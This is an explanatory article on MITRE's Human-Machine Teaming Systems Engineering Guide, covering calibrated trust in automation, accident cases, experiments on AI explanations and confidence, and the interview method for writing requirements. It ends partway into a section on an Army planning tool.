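# MITRE's Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide and its research on trust in autonomy

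## Why MITRE wrote the guide, and what calibrated trust means

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* is a handbook for designing systems that can take part in such a team, from unmanned aircraft to planning software for an army staff. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, published it in December 2018. Patricia McDermott, Cindy Dominguez, Nicholas Kasdaglis, Matthew Ryan and Isabel Trahan of MITRE wrote it with Alexander Nelson of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The guide is MITRE's own advice and is not government policy.

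MITRE wrote the guide to help system developers, but its intended readers are the human factors professionals and cognitive engineers who work alongside them. These specialists study how people notice, judge and decide at work, and they already know how to interview experts. The guide uses "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably for technology that does work a person would otherwise do, because that technology can range from a single automated feature to full autonomy.

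### Relying too much and too little

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its watch officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from that spot. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). According to an NTSB letter on the accident, 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS receiver's antenna cable had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and from then on it no longer corrected for wind, current or sea. Over time, NTSB found, an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest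 of its track.

The board named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge as the probable cause. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, criticized this finding as too narrow because the board had focused on automation and neglected the basics. For instance, nobody had reset the depth alarm from 0 to 3 meters on leaving Bermuda. At 3 meters, it would have sounded over shoals that the ship crossed earlier. The board also listed poor international standards for training, and for designing and testing such bridges, as contributing factors. The officers relied too much on the system, but its designers had also given it no way to detect this failure.

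Military operators have made similar mistakes with worse results. During the 2003 war in Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defense system had three friendly-fire incidents, and the two that involved coalition aircraft killed three people. In some of these incidents, a human operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the operators' readiness to believe the system to Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default, training by rote drill, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays and software. It is fair to say that the crews relied too much on the system,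 but an explanation of why they did so also has to consider their guidance and training and the system itself.

Operators can also make the opposite error and trust automation too little. In field research in the 1980s, Shoshana Zuboff found that some paper mill operators rejected the automated controllers their employers had installed, so the mills lost part of the benefit. She also found that operators with earlier exposure to computers accepted automation more readily, and that trust in a new system grew in stages, from trial and error, through an understanding of how the technology worked, to something like faith. Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, retell the paper mill case alongside that of the Royal Majesty in *Trust in automation* (2004), their review of research on how people come to rely on machines.

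Lee and See took two terms for these failures from earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. *Misuse* is relying on automation when the assumptions it depends on do not hold, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that could do the job.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or another person. Twenty years later, in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (2024), MITRE researchers Dorton and Stanley still called this the most broadly accepted definition for AI, robotics and autonomy. They added that trust matters in practice because people who do not trust an AI tool will refuse it or work around it, however well it performs.

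The important word in the definition is "attitude". Other scholars had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable after acting. Lee and See distinguished these using Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude that can influence reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it.

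An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet not do so because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people use a machine, even when their opinion of it stays the same. Designers therefore can't tell from usage logs alone whether operators trust a tool, or whether distrust is the reason they ignore it.

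Calibrated trust matches how much trust the system deserves in the situation. Lee and See graph the person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis, and calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and can lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and can lead to disuse.

Trust that is near the diagonal on average is not enough, so Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability. It is poor if a large change in capability barely changes their trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. In an example from McDermott and colleagues, a targeting system shows its user that it identifies targets over land with 99% accuracy but misses 22% of targets over water. An operator with a single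 overall impression of the system will probably trust it too much over water and may trust it too little over land. The Royal Majesty's officers had a similar problem with changes over time. Their navigation system became much less capable within an hour of leaving port, but they trusted it as much as before.

Lee and See advise designers to focus on the information people use to form their trust. They group it under three headings, which Lee and Neville Moray developed in 1992. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and so whether the operator is using it as they intended. Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. For example, an operator who knows only that a system has performed well has little basis for judging it when conditions change.

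In the guide, McDermott and colleagues make calibration a design goal. Operators should be able to tell when they can rely on the automation, when they need to watch it more closely, and when its performance has become unacceptable. The guide also adopts Lee and See's advice to design for appropriate trust "rather than greater trust". Its example is an automatic landing system that regulators have certified only for crosswinds of up to 10 knots. A pilot should understand from the design itself that the system is no help in a stronger crosswind, where more confidence in it would make things worse.

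Simply making people more suspicious would not work either. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to sort people by their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting group detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the less trusting group. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One surprising result is not enough to support a much stronger conclusion, but it does count against the assumption that a trusting disposition makes operators careless.

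### Lacher's framework: competency, confidence and authority

Calibrated trust has to match something, and a separate group in MITRE's aviation research center had been working on what it should match. Andrew Lacher, Robert Grabowski and Steve Cook presented a framework at an AI symposium in 2014, and Lacher published an updated version as MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017). Its three factors are people, the machine, and the environment in which they operate.

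People come first, and they include far more than operators. Developers, buyers, regulators and the general public all form a view of a system from evidence they observe, evidence others show them, and their own experience and culture. Lacher compares a teenager who grew up with smartphones to a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil. The teenager is much more likely to have confidence in the same self-parking car.

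Lacher uses *competency* to mean a machine's real ability to perform its functions, whether or not anyone can measure it. *Confidence* is what a person has in the machine. Testing usually connects the two, because people who see known inputs produce the expected outputs may become confident that the system will work in service. But test results account for only part of their confidence. People often also want to know that a system is doing the right thing for the right reasons, which requires the operator to understand why it behaves as it does. Because a machine can detect its environment only through its sensors, competency includes interpreting that environment correctly.

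Lacher combines these pieces to define trustworthiness as a system's actual competency, given how much authority people have granted it and the possible consequences of its actions. Trustworthiness therefore depends on how a system is used as well as on its hardware and software. Engineers can make a system more trustworthy by improving it, and its owners can do so by giving it less to decide or using it where mistakes would do less harm.

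That suggests designers could introduce a new system by first constraining what it may do, so that failures have limited consequences, and then relaxing the constraints as confidence grows. Aviation regulators already do this with twin-engine airliners. They limit how far these planes may fly from a suitable diversion airport, in case one engine fails, and extend that limit as the engine type builds up a record of reliability.

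Lacher concludes that people's trust in a system should not exceed its trustworthiness or, "in other words", that its authority should correspond to its demonstrated competency. These are not quite the same rule. Lacher concedes that trustworthiness may be hard to observe or measure, and harder as systems grow more complex, whereas demonstrated competency is what the tests and service record have shown so far. If the tests left out the conditions under which a system fails, people can match its authority to the evidence and still give it too much. The Royal Majesty's autopilot, for example, had presumably done well on crossings where the antenna cable stayed connected. The rule about trust also sets only an upper limit. The paper-mill operators who refused to use working controllers would have satisfied it, but their distrust counts as an error under Lee and See's concept of calibration,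 which covers too little trust as well as too much.

Defense organizations have not settled on one vocabulary for trust. Lacher follows a National Research Council report in calling trust a belief, while Lee and See call it an attitude. The Defense Department's Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) also defines trust as a belief, about the actions to expect from another party. It treats calibration as mutual, so each party's willingness to trust should align with the other's trustworthiness, but McDermott and colleagues apply calibrated trust only to the human operator. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that advises the Pentagon, start from the authority who must approve a system. They ask whose trust is needed, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence justifies. Their approach is close to Lacher's, but it concerns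 a very different judgment from the one a pilot makes moment to moment in a crosswind.

### Research that engineers did not use

By 2017, a usable account of trust in automation had been available for more than a decade. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) argued in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, a paper for a conference on naturalistic decision making, that it was not reaching the people who build military systems. Program managers, systems engineers and developers were mostly unfamiliar with the findings, and those who did come across them might lack the background to apply them. There was no systematic process for using the research when engineering a complex system. Users and designers said they wanted "transparency", for example, but it was unclear what a system would have to do to provide it.

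The authors give this diagnosis as their own observation. They did not survey program offices or count the projects that had ignored the literature, so the size of the gap is unknown. They do cite earlier research on the effects of "clumsy" automation, including brittle performance, miscalibrated trust and users who will not accept the system.

The team's remedy was to rewrite the research as requirements, a form engineers already use. A requirement states what a system "shall" do, ideally precisely enough that someone can check whether the system does it. To produce a general set, the team searched the applied literature in 2016 and 2017, covering human-automation interaction, trust in machines, human-robot teaming and cases where cockpit automation surprises pilots. They screened 76 papers for those most likely to yield guidance they could cite, and summarized 39, extracting principles,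 key terms and anything that resembled a requirement. They identified ten common themes, including calibrated trust, then sorted the guidance by theme and reworded it, tagging requirements with the number of their source.

McDermott and colleagues derived one of the calibrated-trust requirements from a 2014 conference paper by Joe, O'Hara, Medema and Oxstrand on what automation needs in order to work well in a team with people. The requirement states that a system shall convey its reliability in different contexts, separating situations where people can rely on it from those that call for more oversight and those where its performance is unacceptable. An engineer can act on this requirement, though it leaves open where the boundaries lie for any given system.

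The team chose papers for how much citable guidance they offered, which is sensible for a handbook but does not ensure that the evidence is strong. Neither the 2017 paper nor the guide grades the requirements by how well the research supports them. Some of the support is thin. In the 2018 guide, seven of the nine requirements on helping people generate and compare possible solutions cite the same source. The team calls the general requirements "evidence-based" because they come from published research, not because anyone had tested the requirements themselves on a working system.

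The authors knew that a general list of requirements would not fit any particular system without changes. In 2017 they planned to tailor the list in two domains, using interviews with experienced operators to fill in the detail. They also planned to write up the procedure so that other development teams could repeat it, and that write-up became the guide.

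## The ten design themes and the requirements under them

The guide contains about 140 general requirements, nearly all of which begin "The automation/autonomy shall". McDermott and colleagues sort them into nine themes. A tenth theme, design process, contains advice for designers, worded with "should" rather than "shall".

| Theme | What it asks for | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the automation is doing, how far along it is, and what its recommendations rest on | An autonomous telescope closes its dome and notifies the user that the reason is high wind |
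| Predictability | People can tell what the automation will do next and where the situation is heading | A green "armed" light on an autopilot panel means that a descent will begin automatically at the glide path |
| Directing attention | The automation alerts people to important changes in time for them to act, and interrupts only when it should | An assistant flags a missed step in a life-critical process at once, but holds new sensor data for two minutes until the process is over |
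| Exploring the solution space | The automation quickly generates plans that really differ, and helps people compare them | A planner locks the parts of a plan that cannot change, such as the location of certain forces |
| Adaptability | The automation recognizes unexpected situations and has more than one way to handle them | Sudden bad weather disrupts eight drone missions, so an assistant starts calculating new routes for the operator to review |
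| Directability | People can redirect, stop or override the automation | An operator changes which sensors the system monitors first |
| Calibrated trust | People can tell when and how much to trust the automation | A targeting system's accuracy figures show that it does worse in rain |
| Common ground | People and automation keep track of each other's goals and assumptions | A planner and the software each list their top three estimated threats in a shared window |
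| Information presentation | People can grasp what the data mean without extra calculation | A weather display plots humidity over time, so that the current reading has a context |
| Design process | Designers study the work and keep testing their ideas against it | Designers treat a concept as a hypothesis until evidence supports or refutes it |

These requirements are looser than the ones engineers usually write. Many combine several ideas, and some include the reasoning behind them. Testers could not check some of them as written. For example, one requires the automation to behave predictably "under all circumstances", which no finite set of tests could confirm. McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to choose the parts that matter for their own system and write narrower requirements from them.

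### How the themes depend on one another

Calibrated trust depends most obviously on observability, because operators can match their trust to a system's capability only if they know something about what it is doing and under what conditions. If the telescope's dome closed without explanation, an astronomer could not tell a sensible response to wind from a fault, and might start overriding a system that works. Another observability requirement is that the automation should explain its real errors, so that people do not give up on it after a failure with an understandable cause.

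Predictability is much the same as observability, but about the future. Common ground differs from observability because it works in both directions, so the automation also has to track changes in what its users want. This affects trust as well. For example, a route planner that still prioritizes speed after its operator has decided to save fuel may give bad advice even if its calculations are correct. Directing attention covers what deserves an interruption and when, while the related theme of information presentation covers how to format the information so that people notice it.

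McDermott and colleagues identified these links in interview data from two domains. They suggest that a team that finds one theme important should also look at the themes most closely related. That is a reasonable use of interviews, but they can't establish that making a system more observable will improve its users' calibration.

### What the calibrated-trust requirements ask for

The guide has eleven requirements for calibrated trust. The first three are about understanding the automation. Its faults should be predictable, because an operator can plan around a system that fails over water but not around one that fails at random. It should also show how reliable it is in different contexts and explain any past drops in its performance.

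One of the guide's examples is a targeting system that is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain. If 80% of days are dry and the system handles the same number of targets every day, its average accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 93% = 97%. But its error rate is 3.5 times as high in rain (7%) as in dry weather (2%). Of every 1,000 targets, the system gets 16 wrong on dry days and 14 wrong on wet days, so nearly half of its errors come on a fifth of the days. An operator who knows only the average will expect three errors per 100 targets in the rain instead of seven.

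Knowing the reason for the drop also helps operators decide where to put extra effort, which they could not work out from an accuracy score alone. In the example, rain makes the system worse at finding targets, so operators should focus more on searching areas where it has found nothing than on rechecking the targets it has marked.

Five more requirements are meant to keep people from relying on the automation too much or too little. One is to minimize false alarms, since people who hear too many may start to ignore the real ones. But for a detector of a given quality, raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms also means missing more real events, which the requirement leaves out. A designer who followed this requirement alone could make the targeting system's problem in the rain worse.

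The other four require the automation to adapt to individual users' needs, to show its purpose, process and performance (the three headings from Lee and See), to give insight into how it reached its results, and to convey its assumptions. For instance, a planning system might let operators see how much weight each factor carried in a calculation. In another example, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and tells the pilot that it did not consider the wind, so the pilot knows to check it.

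Under the last three requirements, users should be able to view the sources of information, see how certain the information is, and see when the system last updated it. Showing the update time is probably the easiest of the eleven requirements to build and test. On the Royal Majesty, a prominent display of the time of the last satellite fix might have given the officers a reason to doubt their position.

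The general requirements are supposed to cite their sources, but four of these eleven have no citations, including those on assumptions, insight into calculations and update times.

### When automation has the final say

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Before it does, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other. The system pulls up when their tips touch, which marks the last possible moment for a maneuver. Pilots can see at a glance how long they have left to act themselves. The display shows only the timing, so a pilot who suspected that the system had misjudged the terrain would need other information to confirm it.

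Auto-GCAS is also a good test of a contradiction in the guide. Under the directability requirements, automation must not remove the operator from command or prevent the operator from exceeding normal limits when the operator considers it necessary. The design-process advice is that automation should always remain subordinate to the operator, yet the same page advises designers to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. The contradiction arises because the guide takes its rules about subordination from Charles Billings's 1997 work on aviation automation and its advice about final authority from Lee and See.

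McDermott and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that the requirements may contradict each other because not all of them are meant for a single system. That explanation is adequate for an army planning tool, whose users have time to overrule the tool. It is less adequate for Auto-GCAS, where there are strong reasons for both rules, since a pilot may need to fly very low on purpose but may also lose consciousness and be unable to pull up.

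One directability requirement partly addresses this problem by allowing automation to initiate actions as long as people can redirect or stop it. A designer could let the system begin the pull-up and let the pilot cancel it. But the maneuver starts at the last possible moment, so the pilot has almost no time to decide whether to cancel. The guide gives no criterion for when a decision is urgent enough to hand over to the automation.

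Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) take a firmer position in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. One of their fourteen design rules, "Defer to People", requires that users be able to take full control, because users are responsible for the results. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control, in two crashes that killed 346 people. Under another rule, technology should be no more assertive than it needs to be, on a scale from displaying nothing to "takeover". A third rule is that people need enough time to intervene, as well as a control.

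These rules fit the 737 MAX well, but a designer who applied them strictly might never build Auto-GCAS. In both cases, the automation moves the aircraft's nose without the pilot's approval. The important difference is whether the automation or the pilot is more likely to be right at that moment, and what happens if the wrong one prevails. Lacher's principle that authority should match demonstrated competency handles this better than a general rule that the pilot or the automation always prevails, but it requires good evidence of how the system performs in those moments.

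Other conflicts would arise within almost any single system. The guide requires automation to be predictable, but also to change its behavior as the operator's workload changes. It requires displays to combine information into a single coherent picture, but also to let users inspect the separate sources. A designer can try to do both by putting the sources one click away from the summary, although an operator under time pressure may never open them.

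### Experiments on explanations, confidence and sources

Several recent experiments tested the kinds of information that the calibrated-trust requirements cover. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten difficult visual puzzles each, in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without AI help solved 24.6% of them, and groups who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Some groups also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of what had influenced the AI, or the probability it gave to each option. None of these made a significant difference compared with showing the answer alone.

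In a smaller study of 27 people, the same researchers showed participants the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. After the explanation, participants' average confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, even though their accuracy did not improve (49.8% before and 48.8% after).

The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people worked in four groups with an AI that was again right 60% of the time. People who read an explanation written by a language model answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for people who also saw probabilities. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument line by line, which is harder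 with a description of a visual pattern. The groups had only 20 people each, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. Still, the contrast is a problem for a general requirement to provide "insight", because the same kind of explanation helped a lot with one task and not at all with the other.

The puzzle study also has some bearing on final authority. Cohen and colleagues afterwards calculated the score for a rule that takes the AI's answer whenever its top probability is far enough ahead of the next one, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. Nobody tried the rule on a new group, but the calculation suggests that people were not making full use of the confidence information they saw.

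People might do better with practice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. After each judgment, they were told the correct answer. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. People can evidently adjust to a biased confidence score as long as a higher number still means a better chance of being right. They also need feedback, which is often missing in military work. For example, the operator may never find out that the targeting system missed a target in the rain.

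*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) is also a fairly direct test of the guide's requirement to let users view information sources. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, and others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. Seeing that the two sources agreed made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right, but seeing that they disagreed did not change people's decisions.

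Mishra and colleagues arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. This isolated the effect of the display, but it also made agreement useless as evidence, so people lost nothing by ignoring disagreement. With two independent sensors, agreement would often be useful evidence. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that visible sources automatically help people catch errors, but it can't settle whether they would help where agreement is informative.

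None of these participants were military operators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer by comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, a crude version of the guide's requirement to convey reliability. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from a tested source and 4.6% of the time after advice from an untested one. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

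Kahn and colleagues also looked at the easier tasks in which an AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases and the public in 9.0%. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, so the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. The researchers think the cadets' training may explain the difference in switching to wrong answers, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public also took the survey three years earlier. The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the label, so the cadets were responding to a description that was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Their response shows that a statement about testing can influence trained users, so it is important that such statements are accurate.

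### Why design guidance has had little effect

MITRE's team thought that designers were ignoring useful research. Nearly five years after the guide came out, researchers from Ohio State University and the company Charles River Analytics made a very similar diagnosis in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023). They argued that forty years of work in cognitive systems engineering had produced plenty of design guidance but no large-scale impact. They blamed this partly on a failure to translate the principles into language and tools that designers and other decision-makers could use.

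Their own translation was a preliminary list of ten requirements for machines in "joint activity", meaning work that more than one person or machine contributes to. Jalaeian and colleagues later developed it into their fourteen heuristics, which are short rules for judging a design. They grouped the rules by what a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, shift perspective and coordinate. The list has about a tenth as many items as the guide, so it is easier to use for reviewing a finished display but gives an engineer much less to put in a specification.

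The two lists share many items, including explanations, predictable behavior and data in context. They differ on how well machines can detect their own limits. The guide requires automation to be aware of its capabilities and to inform the operator when they do not match the task. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that automation cannot reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong, so displays should let people compare that picture with other information about what is really happening. The Royal Majesty's undetected switch to dead reckoning supports their view. The guide's requirement is still worth meeting for known weaknesses, such as rain, but it can't cover failures that nobody anticipated.

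Poor translation is a plausible reason for the lack of impact, but the experiments suggest another. Even designers who understood the guide's requirements perfectly would not know whether an explanation or a probability would help their own users, because that seems to depend on the task.

Jalaeian and colleagues tested whether practitioners could understand and apply their heuristics as worded. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs, and after revisions another thirteen each scored two technologies from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied"). The researchers did not test whether people make better decisions with systems that score well, and they write that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

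## From expert interviews to requirements, and the defense projects that did it

McDermott and colleagues adapt the general requirements to a particular system in three steps. The team interviews people who know the job, sorts the notes by theme, and then writes the requirements. The interviews are a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying how experts notice, judge and decide at work. In *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, a handbook MITRE produced for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020) estimate that a related method, a full "cognitive work analysis", takes several researchers three months to a year for a complex field. The guide's interviews take about 90 minutes each because they cover only what experts would need from an automated partner.

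### Choosing the themes and the experts

In 2017, McDermott and colleagues proposed a short "triage" to narrow an interview from all ten themes to between three and five. A theme deserves attention if it comes up throughout the system, is hard to get right, or is something the mission depends on. One triage question is whether the automation controls something physical, such as where a telescope points, or works only on data, as a planning tool does. Observability and directability probably matter more for the telescope, since people need to see what the automation is doing to it and may have to step in.

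The 2018 guide is less strict. Teams can choose themes through pilot interviews or by talking to developers and program managers. The authors chose six for an Army battalion's planning tool. Asking developers is quick, but MITRE's team had described developers as mostly unfamiliar with the research. If they wrongly dismiss a theme, the interviews are unlikely to correct the mistake, because nobody will ask about it.

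In the guide, McDermott and colleagues define subject-matter experts as people with recent experience doing the job or training others to do it. They recommend interviewing at least three to five per role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. They call this a bare minimum, meant to keep one or two people's experience from skewing the results.

Three interviews is a low minimum. Suppose one operator in five would mention a certain problem. If a team picks three operators at random, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.8³, or 51%. With five operators the chance is 33%, and with ten it is 11%. If half of all operators would mention a problem, three interviews would miss it only about one time in eight. So the method should catch most everyday frustrations, but a team can't conclude from a few interviews that a rarer problem doesn't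 exist.

### Ninety minutes with an expert

The first 30 minutes are introductory. The interviewer describes the planned system, then asks about the expert's experience, their three to five main tasks, and which of those are the hardest mentally. The interviewer next asks about the automation they already use and its shortcomings. If there is time, the interviewer asks the expert to describe a difficult incident, such as a time when communications were poor or the expert had too much to do.

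For the battalion tool, the interviewers explained that the software would read a plan drawn on a digital map, simulate it and predict the outcome. The guide also tells interviewers to reassure experts that the automation will not replace them. This may help experts speak freely, but an interviewer can rarely guarantee that it is true.

The remaining 60 minutes go to the Knowledge Audit, which MITRE adapted from a technique that Laura Militello and R. J. B. Hutton published in 1998. The original asks experts for short, concrete examples of the skills that separate them from novices, such as spotting an anomaly or improvising when the standard procedure would not work. One of its optional questions is about times when experience kept the expert from being fooled by the equipment. MITRE's version keeps most of the original headings but directs many of the questions at the automation. For example:

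- What do you want the automation to tell you while it is working for you?
- Are there conditions in which your system usually gives unreliable information, such as a canyon where communications fail?
- If the government gave you a robot teammate like C-3PO, what would you want it to do, and what would you not want it to do?

Most of the headings also have a list of things to listen for, such as likely faults and situations that need more oversight. Interviewers should not share these lists with interviewees, and should press for specific incidents when an answer sounds like a textbook.

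An operator who answers the canyon question by describing a loss of communications is reporting something that happened, while one who answers the C-3PO question by describing an ideal robot is guessing about a system that nobody has built. That guess may be wrong even if it is sincere. McDermott and colleagues single out the robot questions as especially useful, and they may well be the best way to get an expert talking. But in the experiments on explanations and confidence scores, information that people might reasonably have asked for often failed to improve their decisions. Answers about imagined systems are therefore a good source of ideas, but those ideas need testing before they become fixed requirements.

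### Sorting the notes

After the interviews, the team merges its notes into one document per expert and may send it to the expert for corrections. Someone then labels each answer with its themes, which researchers call coding. One person in the battalion interviews wanted to override the software's analysis using the intelligence officer's expertise, because a dry creek bed on the route might be impassable after three days of rain. McDermott and colleagues coded this as directability. They advise using no more than two or three codes per statement and keeping enough context for the statement to make sense on its own. For example, the answer "Yes, it takes into account the terrain" means little unless the note also records that the question was about how the tool calculates movement times.

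In formal research, more than one person codes each document, and the team calculates how often they agree. McDermott and colleagues think this is usually beyond the time scale and goals of requirements work, but that it might be necessary if coders interpret the themes very differently. A team that never compares its coders' work may not notice such differences. Teams that divide up the interviews should therefore first have everyone code the same document and discuss the discrepancies, which takes less work than having several people code every document.

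This is mostly a reasonable compromise. If a coder had put the creek bed under adaptability, the team would probably still have written a requirement for an override. The risk is greater when time is short, because the guide then suggests, as one option, writing requirements only for the themes with the most codes. Those counts depend on who did the coding and on what the interviewers asked. A theme they asked about twice as often will tend to collect more quotations, whether or not it matters more to the work.

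### Two routes to a requirement

The team can write its results as requirements or as user stories, which take the form "As a (role), I want (what) so that (why)". User stories leave more room for context and suit agile development, in which programmers build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. Either way, the team works through one theme at a time.

The top-down route starts from general requirements, such as the directability requirement that operators shall be able to redirect the automation's tasks to achieve operational goals. For an autonomous telescope, the team looks through the interview notes for tasks that an operator might need to redirect and writes a requirement for each. McDermott and colleagues give two examples of such requirements, which say that the operator shall be able to change the telescope's scan pattern and to redirect the automation if it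 starts to close the dome.

Both are specific enough to test. But even after tailoring, the second does not specify whether an operator has the final authority to keep the dome open in a dangerously high wind. An engineer would need to add a limit or deliberately decide against one.

The bottom-up route starts from the quotations. The team groups similar ones under the subheadings of a theme and writes a user story for each group. The battalion interviews produced these results for calibrated trust:

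| What the experts said | What the user story asks for |
|---|---|
| They wanted to "fact check before orders are generated" | Access to the sources behind tasking orders, whether a person or a computer supplied the information |
| Confirmation that others had received a change would have saved them from phoning around | A history of updates, with who made each change, when, and when other users received it |
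| "Like to see the assumptions" | Access to the assumptions and inputs behind automated analyses |
| The system should indicate its confidence in its recommendations | Confidence levels, with an explanation of the data used and how the system calculated them |

Designers might not have thought of the item in the second row without the interviews. None of the general requirements for calibrated trust covers whether colleagues have seen an update, but a battalion has a serious problem if its units are working from different versions of an order.

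The story in the last row goes beyond the evidence for it. The person quoted asks only for an indication of confidence, and the authors added the explanation. It fits the general requirements, but a developer reading the story could easily assume that a user had asked for it.

All four stories also leave out the "so that" part. The guide has better examples under observability, such as a planner who wants projections of fuel use, and their uncertainty, to plan resupply. A developer who knows the reason can work out that the projections must cover at least the time it takes to deliver fuel.

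### Advanced IMPACT and the heuristic evaluation

The guide also includes a heuristic evaluation for reviewing existing systems. Users rate the system high, medium or low on each theme, describe what it does well and what it should do better, then choose the three themes most relevant to it. The printed form has questions on eight themes but none on directability, although directability is among the nine themes users can choose from at the end.

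In July 2017, before publishing the guide, MITRE piloted the evaluation on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles at once. US military laboratories and partners from the Five Eyes countries had developed the prototype and used it in experiments. Operators direct the vehicles by calling "plays", preset tasks that the software plans in detail.

The evaluation found several good features. When an operator called a play, a green progress bar showed how far the software had got and what it was doing, such as "retrieving routes". Operators could quickly pause or cancel plays, and the system rerouted vehicles around newly restricted airspace.

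The system also had gaps. Some plays started automatically and appeared in the list without explanation, so operators had to investigate why. If the software could not meet an operator's preferences for a plan, it did not explain the reason. Moving vehicles between plays was too slow and difficult. A vehicle with a failed sensor continued its task until the operator noticed and intervened.

These findings are specific enough for a developer to act on, and the evaluation took fewer resources than a full experiment. But McDermott and colleagues do not report how many people took part, whether the developers fixed the problems, or whether operators then performed better. The pilot tested whether the questions produced useful answers, but it did not test a system designed with the guide.

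MITRE had written the evaluation as a questionnaire, and people's first few answers were useful, but later ones became shorter and less informative. The main lesson was to use an interview instead, which McDermott and colleagues recommend because people can expand on an answer without writing it all down and the interviewer can follow up. For instance, if an operator wants the availability of vehicles to be more prominent, the interviewer can ask what that might look like. The advice is sensible, but it is based on the questionnaire's shortcomings, not on a comparison of the two formats.

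### Planning tools and displays

The best-documented later use at MITRE is the Army's AI Course of Action Recommender. Army staffs wargame a plan by stepping through it to work out how the enemy might react and how their own side would respond. An Army colonel wrote in 2019 that battalion staffs still analyzed the enemy's options by hand, much as they had 30 years before. The Recommender was meant to help with this analysis.

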